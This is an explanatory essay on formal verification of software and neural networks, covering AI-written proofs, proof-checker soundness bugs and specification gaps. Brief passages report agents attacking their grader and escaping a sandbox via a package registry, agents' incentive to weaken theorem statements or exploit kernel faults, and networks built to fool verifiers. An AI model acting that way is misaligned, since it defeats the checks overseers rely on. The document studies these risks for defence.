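Most of these properties are forms of *local robustness*, which means that small changes to one particular input do not change the network's answer. If each of the 3,072 colour values in an image can stay the same or move one step up or down, the proof covers 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, versions of the image. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size, and the proof covers none outside this small neighbourhood, so the next photograph needs its own proof.

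*Global robustness* requires that small changes to the input make little difference to the output anywhere. To prove it, Katz and colleagues compared the outputs of two copies of a network on neighbouring inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and they succeeded only on small networks. Similarly, the safety certificates in the table must hold across the whole space of states, and none has more than 4,000 parameters.

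Frontier language models are much larger than any of these. Developers often keep the sizes secret, but a model with a trillion parameters would be more than 7,000 times the size of VGG-16. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* said in 2024 that even a model with a few billion parameters was far beyond what verification tools could usefully handle. The competition gives little reason to think this has changed. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists the same VGG-16 network as the largest, as in the year before, although the number of tools rose from seven to thirteen.

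Parameter counts are only part of the gap. The transformers in the table have just two or three layers, and researchers simplified them because transformers are hard to verify. The properties also differ in kind, since most of what people want from a chatbot is not easy to write down, unlike "the label stays the same" for an image.

The benchmark closest to chatbots concerns small filters that recognise certain sentences, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs classifies the sentence from 30 such numbers. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the same classification to every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings. The proof covers this network but not the language model that produced the numbers.

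### Finding the reason why a property holds

A short proof is useful only if somebody finds it, and finding an invariant is usually harder than checking one, as with the two-button counter. A programmer often has a reason to believe a program will work, and a proof can start from that reason. Nobody writes down such a reason when a neural network is trained, so researchers have to discover how the network works before they can base a proof on that knowledge.

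Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much such understanding helps in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's parameters how it computes its answers. They trained very small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on how often the models were right. They compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs with different random starts.

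The simplest strategy is to run the model on every possible list. There are 64⁴ lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, or about 16.8 million. Running them all gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. It quickly becomes impossible for longer lists, since there are about 10³⁶ lists of twenty numbers.

A shorter proof uses the way the model works. Roughly, the model attends most to the largest number in the list and copies it to the output. If we can show from the parameters that the largest number always gets enough attention, and that the copying step then favours the right answer, we don't need to run every list. It is enough to examine how small groups of numbers interact, and there are only 64³, or about 262,000, groups of three.

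Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. A proof that doesn't check every list has to assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out, and those worst cases may never occur together in a real list. The range calculation in the previous section lost precision for the same reason.

When a proof relied on a more faithful account of the model's workings, it gave a tighter bound for its length. But each model's parameters also contained small, irregular errors that seemed to have no structure to understand, and a short proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all add up. The researchers identify this as a key obstacle, and it will probably be worse in a large model, where errors can accumulate over many layers.

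These were toy models, and the bounds concerned accuracy, so they allowed for some wrong answers. A guarantee that a model never does something cannot rely on a loose bound. Still, the experiment separates the work of finding a reason from the length of the proof, which are easy to confuse. AI systems that are good at mathematics can reduce the work of finding a reason, but they cannot make a proof shorter than the shortest one that exists.

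### When a proof is easier than testing

Sometimes a property follows directly from a system's design. Suppose a neural network recommends a dose of a drug, and the last line of the program replaces any recommendation above 10 milligrams with 10. The program never recommends more than 10 milligrams, and the same one-line proof works whether the network has a hundred parameters or a trillion. Someone who couldn't see the code could not establish this with any number of tests.

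Properties like this tend to be modest. Proving that the dose stays within its limit does not show that 10 milligrams is the right dose for a given patient. *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives a similar example, that a language model's probabilities for the next word lie between 0 and 1, and contrasts it with the higher-level claims people actually want to make about a model.

Proofs also have an advantage when failures are too rare to sample. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p takes about 3/p tests without a failure, while the work a proof takes does not depend on p. By breaking the problem into parts, chip designers have proved correct a circuit that divides 64-bit numbers, using seven and a half hours of computing. A machine that tested a billion divisions a second would complete 2.7 × 10¹³ tests in that time. If all of them passed, the 95% bound on the failure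 rate would be about one in nine trillion, so more than 10²⁵ of the 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs could still give a wrong answer.

Engineers can also design a system to make proofs about it easier. How hard a proof is depends on how a network is written as well as on what it computes. For example, a tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its output on any input, so both versions give the same test results. The tool replaces ReLUs that always behave the same way in the region of interest with ones that may switch, which forces the verifier to consider more cases.

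Designers can make a proof easier by choosing a structure that verifiers handle well. *Two-level lattice* networks, for example, have their own fast verification algorithms. Another option is *certified training*, which trains a network to have outputs that a verifier can bound tightly.

Certified training lowers accuracy. One network that Ladner and colleagues describe, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, well below what ordinary training achieves. The verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 for 66.0% of the images. For a similar network that had to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

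Making the first network wider raised its accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the share of images with a proof to 60.3%. The wider network is not necessarily less robust. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.3% of the images, compared with 6.6% for the narrower network, and the wider network may be robust on some of the images that timed out.

This tradeoff limits how far developers can go in designing systems for proof. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using verified software wherever it performs as well as machine learning, but does not expect it to do so on the tasks where machine learning is strongest. A developer who wants both a proof and machine learning's performance can sometimes leave the large network unverified and prove a property of a small component around it, as with the limit on the dose.

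## What happened when the same software was tested and proved

Ordinary software is good for comparing the two methods because it is easier to prove things about than neural networks, and much of the most widely used code has already gone through years of automatic testing. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published proofs about 123 open-source libraries that automatic tests had already covered.

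### From a fuzz test to a theorem

*Fuzzing* means testing a program automatically on many random or mutated inputs. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, does this for open-source projects. Each project supplies entry points, which are short functions that take a string of bytes and pass it to the project's code. For a library that reads images, an entry point might try to open the bytes as an image file. The fuzzer calls the function repeatedly with different bytes and records any that make the program crash.

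An entry point is already most of a universal claim. The bytes are the only input, and a machine can recognise a crash. Turning it into a theorem takes four steps:

1. Compile the entry point and the library into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions.
2. Define the machine mathematically, including what each instruction does and how the Linux operating system responds to the program's requests.
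3. Replace the fuzzer's particular string of bytes with a variable x. The theorem is that for every x shorter than 64 MiB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code).
4. Have Claude write a proof for Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean.

The number of different strings shorter than 64 MiB, or about 67 million bytes, has more than 150 million digits. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length of the proofs.

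### What the fuzzers had missed

Claude found hundreds of bugs while trying to prove the software correct. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, as well as logical errors. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory it reserved, which attackers can often exploit.

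One of the faults appears only on a rare input of about 20 MB. Fuzzers mostly try much shorter inputs because those run faster. A hypothetical program with a similar fault might count the commas in a file with a 24-bit counter, then reserve memory for that many items. If the file has exactly 16,777,216 commas, the counter returns to 0, so the program reserves no memory but still writes the items. A random 17 MB file would contain far too few commas to trigger this. But anyone trying to prove the program safe would need the invariant that the counter equals the number of commas read so far, and would find that adding one to a full counter breaks it.

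The study also compared the two methods on seven planted bugs. Random testing missed five, and the proof work missed none. A proof could not have missed a bug that crashes the program on some input under 64 MiB, because such a bug makes the theorem false and a sound checker cannot accept a proof of a false theorem. So the experiment mostly measured the fuzzer, and seven bugs are too few to measure it well. With two of seven found, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such bugs the fuzzer finds is 4% to 71%.

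It is also unclear how much the proofs helped find the hundreds of real bugs. Claude had to account for every instruction that an input could reach, and a capable model that reads code so closely would probably find many bugs even if it never finished a proof. Anthropic describes bugs in most software as easy for AI to find. A fairer comparison would give the same model the same amount of compute twice, once to prove the programs safe and once just to try to break them. The second attempt might find as many bugs.

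According to EconoTimes, the material Anthropic is publishing includes specifications for targets that it could not prove, so the 239 entry points are not a success rate. Claude also patched bugs, and a proof that relies on a patch applies only to the patched program, so it does not protect anyone still running the old version.

### Why the proofs are so long

OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. That ratio is reasonable because a single instruction can require proving several facts. For an instruction that writes to memory, the proof must establish which address it writes to, that the program is allowed to use that address, and that the write does not change anything the rest of the proof relies on.

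A proof about the compiled program has to cover much more code than a proof about the C source. One line of C can become many machine instructions, and the compiled program also contains the standard C library routines it uses, such as those that compare text or reserve memory.

There was also little reason to keep the proofs short, since a machine wrote them and a machine checks them.

The choice of processor also matters. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different C library, glibc. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the RISC-V version of musl, the C library Anthropic and Theorem used, while one glibc version for x86 has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Glibc on x86 also runs about ten times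 as many distinct instructions before a simple program reaches its own first line.

Leip's group started in mid-September 2026 and about six weeks later published a proof covering runs of one x86 program from launch to exit. The theorem describes how every run that reaches the program's main function must end, but it does not rule out a crash in glibc's start-up code.

### Signal's encryption

In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied proofs about compiled code to a property that is harder to test. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe AI agents that proved security properties of libsignal, which implements the protocol of the encrypted messenger Signal. Roughly, the properties are:

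- *Handshake secrecy*: an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that two users agree on when they first make contact.
- *Authentication*: an attacker cannot pass as one of the two users.
- *Forward secrecy*: somebody who steals a user's keys today cannot read earlier messages.
- *Post-compromise security*: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the users' devices have exchanged fresh keys.

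An ordinary fuzzer is not much help in finding key leaks, because a program can leak its keys and still run normally.

One agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then wrote proofs, which counted only if Lean accepted them as proofs of the approved specification. The technical report gives the length of the proofs as about 6.5 million lines, while the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives it as over three million. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, which people have to trust or check for themselves.

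The team also put two old bugs back into a separate copy of the code (Schock, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). For each bug, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure, which is much more informative than a failed attempt to prove it secure.

The main limit of the proofs is their scope. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that they cover a small program built to exercise libsignal's one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library. They therefore don't cover group chats or the app that displays the messages.

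### Testing software that already has a proof

Both projects worked on compiled code partly because compilers have bugs too. Much of the evidence comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr. They built Csmith, the random program generator mentioned in the discussion of processor testing, and spent three years using it to test C compilers.

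Csmith generates C programs whose results the language fully determines. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If two differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong, so the researchers didn't need to know the right answer in advance. They reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

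One of these was CompCert, a compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves like the original program. The proof did not cover the front end, which reads the C code and converts it into a simpler internal form, and Csmith found mistranslations there. Csmith also found bugs in the middle stage of every other compiler, where optimisation takes place, but found none in CompCert's. After the developers fixed the reported bugs, about six CPU-years of testing (the work of one processor running for six years) found no further mistranslations.

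Csmith also exposed an error in the formal definition of the PowerPC processor that CompCert's proof relied on. The definition left out the limit on how large a number an instruction can hold. As a result, for some programs with very large amounts of local data, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too big to fit. The proof was correct for the processor as defined, but the code was unusable on a real one. The assembler, the tool that turns such instructions into binary code, rejected the instruction, so the mistake was visible.

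More recent tests have found faults in similar places. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a buffer overflow. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs, not in the program that the proof was about.

Anthropic's study also included such a test. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. OpenNET reports that the two interpreters gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. They differed on roughly 850, all known edge cases. Presumably the formal account departs from CPython's actual behavior in those cases, which the proof could not have revealed.

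Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, use tests to guard against this kind of gap. They had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's functions into Lean line by line, and tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. A second agent then reviewed the work. So far 4,071 functions have passed, and the project covers 16% of CPython.

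Their proofs are about the copies, and only tests check whether a copy matches the original. The work still produced 418 bug reports, of which about 55 concern faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory from ordinary Python code. Andrews and Zhang attribute this to writing proofs, which requires stating exactly what a function does in every odd case. A bug report is also easy to confirm on the real interpreter, so it is useful even if the copy is imperfect.

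### The falling price of proofs

Until recently, few projects had the resources for a large proof. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), whose developers proved in 2009 that its C code does what its specification requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The kernel itself had 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. The project's own retrospective, cited by Langley (2026) in *We have proof automation now*, found that proving the kernel took about ten times as long as designing and writing it.

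CompCert took somewhat less effort to prove. Its proofs are about eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

| Project | What its authors proved | Lines of formal text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | Compiled code behaves like the source program | 42,000 | 3 person-years |
| seL4 | The kernel's C code meets its specification | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
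| Anthropic and Theorem | No crash from 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MiB | 180 million | A few weeks |
| AlphaProof Code | Four security properties of Signal's one-to-one messaging | 6.5 million | Four weeks |

At seL4's rate of 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because people write shorter proofs than Claude does. The seL4 proof also established a much stronger property than the absence of crashes. The weeks in the last two rows are calendar time, during which many agents could work at once, so they don't measure the computing cost.

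Mathematics gives a better idea of how much work a proof can take. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had expected the work to take years. The proof has 13 million lines, and the agents produced about six billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to write it, or around 460 per line, including their reasoning and failed attempts. About 7% of the proof's substantive lines are left over from an early effort that failed. A human team would probably have removed them, but they don't invalidate the proof.

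In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected this change and argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model. If the model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. By November 2026, Keles thought the prediction had come true, and guessed that AI had multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand.

Keles sees a drawback in that growth. When a proof took years, a researcher's reputation depended on proving something worthwhile, and other experts examined the result closely. Nobody can give that much attention to a thousand times as many theorems, some of which may be trivial.

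A new release of a library compiles to a different program, so a theorem about the old release doesn't apply to it. Langley notes that the seL4 group had to structure its proofs carefully to limit the work after each change, and thinks such structuring may matter much less if a model can redo the proof. That seems right as long as the specification stays the same, but if the release adds a feature, somebody still has to decide what the feature should do.

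### Where the specifications came from

In all these cases, most of the specification existed before anyone started on the proof. OSS-Fuzz already counted a crash as a failure, and cryptographers had defined forward secrecy long before. In part of Anthropic's work, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the zlib format, a much stronger result than showing that it never crashes.

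Most software has no such document. A later study, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), is about *logic bugs*, in which a program breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the kind of failure that automatic tools detect, and a no-crash proof doesn't rule them out either. For example, an image library that turned every picture upside down could still satisfy the theorem for its entry point.

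None of these theorems is about Claude, either. A language model wrote the proofs, but Rocq and Lean checked them, so people can accept the result without trusting the model. In principle, engineers could use the same method to prove that no user's message can crash the software that runs a chatbot. That proof would cover only crashes, so it would still be valid if the chatbot manipulated its users.

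## What a proof takes for granted

Anyone who relies on one of the no-crash proofs still has to trust Rocq, the logic that Rocq implements, the definition of a crash and the mathematical description of the processor. Kang and Kim argue that a proof of safety doesn't remove all the risk, but moves it to four places:

- *The checker* must be sound, or it may accept something that isn't a proof.
- *The theory*, meaning the axioms and rules of inference, must be consistent, which means that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
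- *The specification* must express what people mean by safety.
- *The model* must match the deployed system, so that the real system can't do anything the model can't do.

The first two conditions are themselves universal claims, so a single accepted non-proof or contradiction would refute one of them. People have to settle the other two by comparing the specification with what they want and the model with the real system, because these are not mathematical questions.

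### The proof checker

Proof assistants keep the trusted code small by having one component, the *kernel*, make the final check of every proof. In 2026, people using AI found several faults in Lean's kernel. Each made it possible to prove "False", a statement from which every other statement follows.

Lean's (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, published in July, describe a fault that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest.

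According to the Lean team's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, on 25 July. The disproof exploited a gap in how Lean's kernel checked certain nested data types. Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.32.2 recommend also using nanoda, an independently written checker without that gap. But Kumar had shown that one file could exploit both the gap in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda, so users needed the latest version of nanoda too.

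In September, version 4.34.0 closed three more routes to a proof of False. Lean's (2026) notes credit Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who found all three using the company's internal models:

- The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test is sound but incomplete, so it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. The kernel stored confirmed equalities in groups, so its answer about A and C depended on what it had tested before. A crafted input used this to build a definition whose parts disagreed.
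- When the kernel could not work out whether a term's type was a logical statement, it answered "no" instead of rejecting the term. This skipped a safeguard. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof as well.
- Lean's runtime counted the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit counter. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter wrap around and corrupt the object.

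The developers fixed all three and added further checks. For example, the kernel now checks the rules it generates for new data types, and it won't compute whole numbers that take up more than 128 MB. Kang and Kim list three broader remedies: checking each proof again with an independent checker, proving the kernel correct in another theory, and keeping the kernel small enough for people to read. A second checker can catch a fault only if it doesn't have the same fault itself, and nanoda had one of the three faults that the developers fixed.

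These faults give little reason to doubt proofs that people wrote in good faith, because the September ones all needed a deliberately constructed input. They are a greater concern when an AI agent is rewarded for getting the kernel to accept its proof, because the agent could construct such an input. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the program that graded them before attacking anything else.

A proof can also depend on more than the kernel. Lean's native_decide feature accepts the result of running compiled code without having the kernel repeat the calculation. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how this led to a contradiction. When Lean's function for extracting part of a text is asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, its logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean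 could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and from that "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof relies on an extra axiom from native_decide, which users see only if they ask Lean to list the proof's axioms.

### The logical theory

Suppose that the checker is sound. A theorem that it accepts then follows from the theory's axioms, but it could still be false if the axioms are bad. For a safety claim, the theory only needs to be consistent. Kang and Kim's argument runs as follows:

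1. Suppose the theory proves that program P is safe, but P is unsafe.
2. Then there are an input x and a number of steps s at which P has done the forbidden thing.
3. Running P on x for s steps is a finite calculation, and any theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce a finite calculation as a proof. So the theory also proves that P does the forbidden thing.
4. The theory has now proved a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

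A consistent theory therefore never proves a false safety claim. But in 1931 Kurt Gödel published a theorem showing that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Such a proof would not be very reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. A stronger theory can prove the first one consistent, but then the same question arises about the stronger theory.

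A consistent theory can still prove false claims that something will eventually happen. For example, if we add the axiom "T is inconsistent" to a consistent theory T, the new theory is still consistent, because T can't prove that the axiom is false. But the new theory proves that a program searching T for a contradiction will eventually find one, which is false because T is consistent.

A theory can turn out to be inconsistent, as Jean-Yves Girard showed for Per Martin-Löf's first type theory, a 1971 ancestor of the theories behind Lean and Rocq. Still, this seems the least worrying of the four places. Every proof in T relies on the same claim that T is consistent, and logicians have studied such claims for a century, whereas each new program needs a new safety claim that could be false.

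### The specification

Suppose a program is meant to sort a list of numbers, but its specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A one-line proof can show this for every input, but it is no use to anyone who wants a sorted list.

Fixing the specification takes several attempts. The table adds one requirement per row and keeps the earlier ones. The input is 3, 1, 1.

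| Requirement | A wrong output that still meets the specification |
|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | The empty list |
| It is as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Every number in the output is in the input | 3, 3, 3 |
| Every number in the input is in the output | 1, 3, 3 |
| Each number appears equally often in both | None |

Even the last version leaves out some requirements. A program that takes a century to sort ten numbers meets it, and so does one that emails a copy of the list to a stranger. If the specification covers only the results a program returns, a program that never finishes also meets it.

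A specification can also be empty because its assumptions can never be satisfied. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example in *The proof is in the spec*, a post for the verification company Runtime Verification. It comes from a benchmark of AI systems that translate mathematics into Lean. The system was given the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45) and made x a natural number in its translation. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

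This seems to be common when AI writes the statement as well as the proof. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5% of the time. They also point out that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. Their company sells help with this problem, but the figures come from academic studies.

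Specifications can be tested. A reviewer can look for an input that satisfies all the assumptions, which would have exposed the problem with x at once. A reviewer can also plant a bug in the program and check whether the specification excludes it, much as the AlphaProof Code team did when it put two old bugs back into Signal's library. One ordinary test would catch the program that returns an empty list, provided somebody looked at the output.

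### The model and the deployed system

Kang and Kim use *schema* to mean the rules that connect a proof's mathematical model to the world, such as which channels of the real system count as inputs. In OpenAI's July incident, the testers treated the package registry as a channel for fetching software, but it could also be made to send requests to other servers. A proof that nothing could escape from an environment modelled this way would have been valid but would not have prevented the agents' escape.

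Arithmetic provides a smaller example that anyone can check. Consider the function

f(x) = x − ((x + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶)

for x from 0 to 1. Over the real numbers, the two large terms cancel and f is always 0, so a proof that f never exceeds 0.5 is easy. But computers usually store such numbers in 64-bit *floating-point* format, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Near 10¹⁶, the numbers that this format can represent are 2 apart. So x + 10¹⁶ rounds to 10¹⁶, the bracket gives 0, and f(x) comes out as x. At x = 1 the program returns 1, twice the proved limit.

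Neural networks consist almost entirely of floating-point arithmetic, and many verifiers treat it as exact. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that attackers can exploit this. They tested image classifiers with a verifier that was supposed to be both sound and complete. By searching near the limit of what the verifier would certify, they found images that the classifiers got wrong even though the verifier had ruled out such errors.

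Careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough either. Changing the order of operations can change a floating-point result: if the computer first subtracts 10¹⁶ from 10¹⁶ and then adds x, f is 0 again. Different chips and software libraries use different orders. In 2025, Attila Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. The networks fooled every verifier the researchers tested, including ones with correct bounds for exact arithmetic. These networks were designed to deceive, and the errors in an ordinary network are usually tiny, but a proof meant to exclude adversaries still has to account for those errors.

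The gap can be much wider when an AI writes the formal model of the program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database with copies on several servers. Etcd uses a published method called Raft to keep the copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AIs scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

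Tolmach and Klaus prefer a mechanical translator because fixing one bad rule in it corrects every translation that used the rule. They also recommend running the model and the program on the same random inputs and comparing the results, as Andrews and Zhang do for Python. Processors and programming languages at least have manuals to check a model against, but whether anyone can model the world well enough to prove an AI system safe is much more disputed.

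### The case against proving programs

Computer scientists were arguing about these gaps long before AI wrote any proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to each other, found new proofs and used the result, not because somebody has derived it formally.

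Proofs that haven't been closely scrutinized are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before anyone found the flaw. An American and a Japanese group of topologists once announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, and neither group could find an error in the other's. A third group's proof eventually supported the Americans.

De Millo and colleagues thought that proofs about programs would never get such scrutiny, because nobody could bear to read them. They imagined a programmer feeding 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and getting back 20,000 lines of proof with the message "VERIFIED". They considered such a verifier out of the question for real programs, and they also doubted that the message would be worth much:

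- The requirements for a program start out informal, so the step from them to a specification is informal too.
- Real requirements are enormous and keep changing. The French national railway's payroll used more than 3,000 rates of pay.
- Designers who believe that a system can't fail remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected none.

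Edsger Dijkstra called an early version of the paper "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Leslie Lamport, who developed much of the theory of safety properties, objected that a theorem either follows from its axioms or doesn't, regardless of any vote.

De Millo and colleagues were right that proofs would be long and that hardly anyone would read them. Their imagined proof has about 67 lines per line of code, and the real one for seL4 has 23. But a proof that nobody reads can still be convincing if a sound checker has accepted it, and seL4 and CompCert have refuted the paper's claim that the message would never read "VERIFIED" for a complex real program.

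People do need to read the specification, the model and the checker, and the paper's point about social processes holds up well there. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) accept that proving and programming are social activities but see no conflict with formal verification, which they think should make collaboration easier. The earlier paper still annoys people. In *a polemical overreach*, Lipton (2019) recounts that when Harry Lewis chose it for an anthology of classic papers, a colleague objected.

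The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). An algorithm is an abstract object, and logic can establish facts about it with certainty. A running program is a physical process, so any conclusion about what it will do depends on premises about the machine running it, which only observation can support. Fetzer allowed that a proof could show how a program would behave if the machine worked as described.

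Ten computer scientists protested to the journal that published the article, and others replied that no serious researcher had ever claimed more than that conditional result. They could be right, and Fetzer's objection, which is essentially Kang and Kim's fourth place, is still correct. It applies equally to the mathematics used to design a bridge, and engineers find that mathematics useful even though the steel may have a hidden crack. The objection doesn't show that proofs about programs are useless, but it does count against anyone who announces a proof without stating the conditions it depends on.

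Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, revisits the 1979 arguments because verification has suddenly become popular. Gavran thinks the main cause is AI coding, which leaves people with programs they don't fully understand and also makes proofs easier to produce. According to Aktagon's summary of the post (2026), the claim that automatic verification is out of reach was plausible in 1979 but is quickly becoming less so, and the worry that a "VERIFIED" stamp would make engineers careless depends on assuming the worst about them. But turning informal requirements into a specification is still an unverified step, and reliability still requires peer review, layered defences and economic tradeoffs that no proof replaces. Gavran also faults the 1979 paper for considering only complete verification, since even a partial formal description can improve a design.

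The dismissal of carelessness seems too quick. If "formally verified" software is multiplying as fast as Keles thinks, most users will see only that label.

### Who checks the assumptions

Keles is fairly confident when somebody reports a bug but much less so when somebody reports having verified a system, even though a proof is supposed to be stronger evidence than a test. The reason is that a bug report is much easier for a person to check. Someone who receives a proof doesn't need to review the proof itself, but does need to review the definitions, the model and the prover, since a mistake in any of them may invalidate the result.

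Bug reports may be easy to check, but no number of them supports the claim that no faults remain. Anyone who needs that claim has to examine assumptions of some kind, and if they rely on tests, one of these is that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

Kang and Kim answer that different proofs can share most of their assumptions. People can examine a checker, a theory or the definition of a processor once and then reuse it. For example, Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 239 entry points all concern the same processor design. An error in its definition could undermine all of them, but it would be in one known place, where every later user has a chance to find it. The text to review is also much shorter than the proofs, and for Signal it is about 0.4% of their length.

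Kang and Kim think everything can be shared except the match with the deployed system. This view is somewhat optimistic about specifications. Thousands of programs can share some specifications, such as the definition of a crash, but others, such as a railway's payroll rules, are useful only to that railway.

Keles suggests making the trusted parts smaller. A proof about compiled code doesn't require modeling the programming language or trusting the compiler, though it still requires models of the processor and operating system. Keles also wants every announcement to list the proof's assumptions, and expects proofs to work much better for a database than for a user interface, where correctness depends partly on taste.

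### Attacks that nobody listed

A security tester works from known kinds of attack, such as buffer overflows, and can't write a test for an unknown kind. A proof of *full functional correctness* doesn't need a list of attacks, because it shows that for every input the program does exactly what its specification requires. The seL4 proof shows this for the kernel's C code.

Suppose a program that decompresses files has been proved to always produce the output the published standard requires. To take over the program, an attacker has to make it do something else, such as run the attacker's own code. The theorem rules this out for every input, including inputs that use tricks invented after the proof. A list of forbidden events, such as crashes and memory errors, gives much weaker protection because it leaves out whatever its writer forgot.

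The argument is good, but it covers only attacks that make the modelled program depart from its specification. Other attacks work even when the program follows it. For example, a few kilobytes of compressed data can correctly decompress to many gigabytes and fill the victim's disk. Fuzzing the verified zlib library also revealed a way to make the program stop serving its users, which was possible because nobody had specified that part of its behaviour.

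A specification can also permit a leak. If it allows any value in an unused field of a message, a program that puts the user's password there still meets it. To rule this out, the specification has to require that the output not depend on the password. This is a property of pairs of runs whose inputs differ only in the password, not of any single run.

Other attacks use physical effects that the model leaves out. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, read secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to fetch data from memory. The processors returned the results their manuals required, and a model that records only results and not timing cannot represent the attack. Rowhammer attacks read the same rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, which can't happen in most models of memory.

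## Proving that a person or an AI will never manipulate

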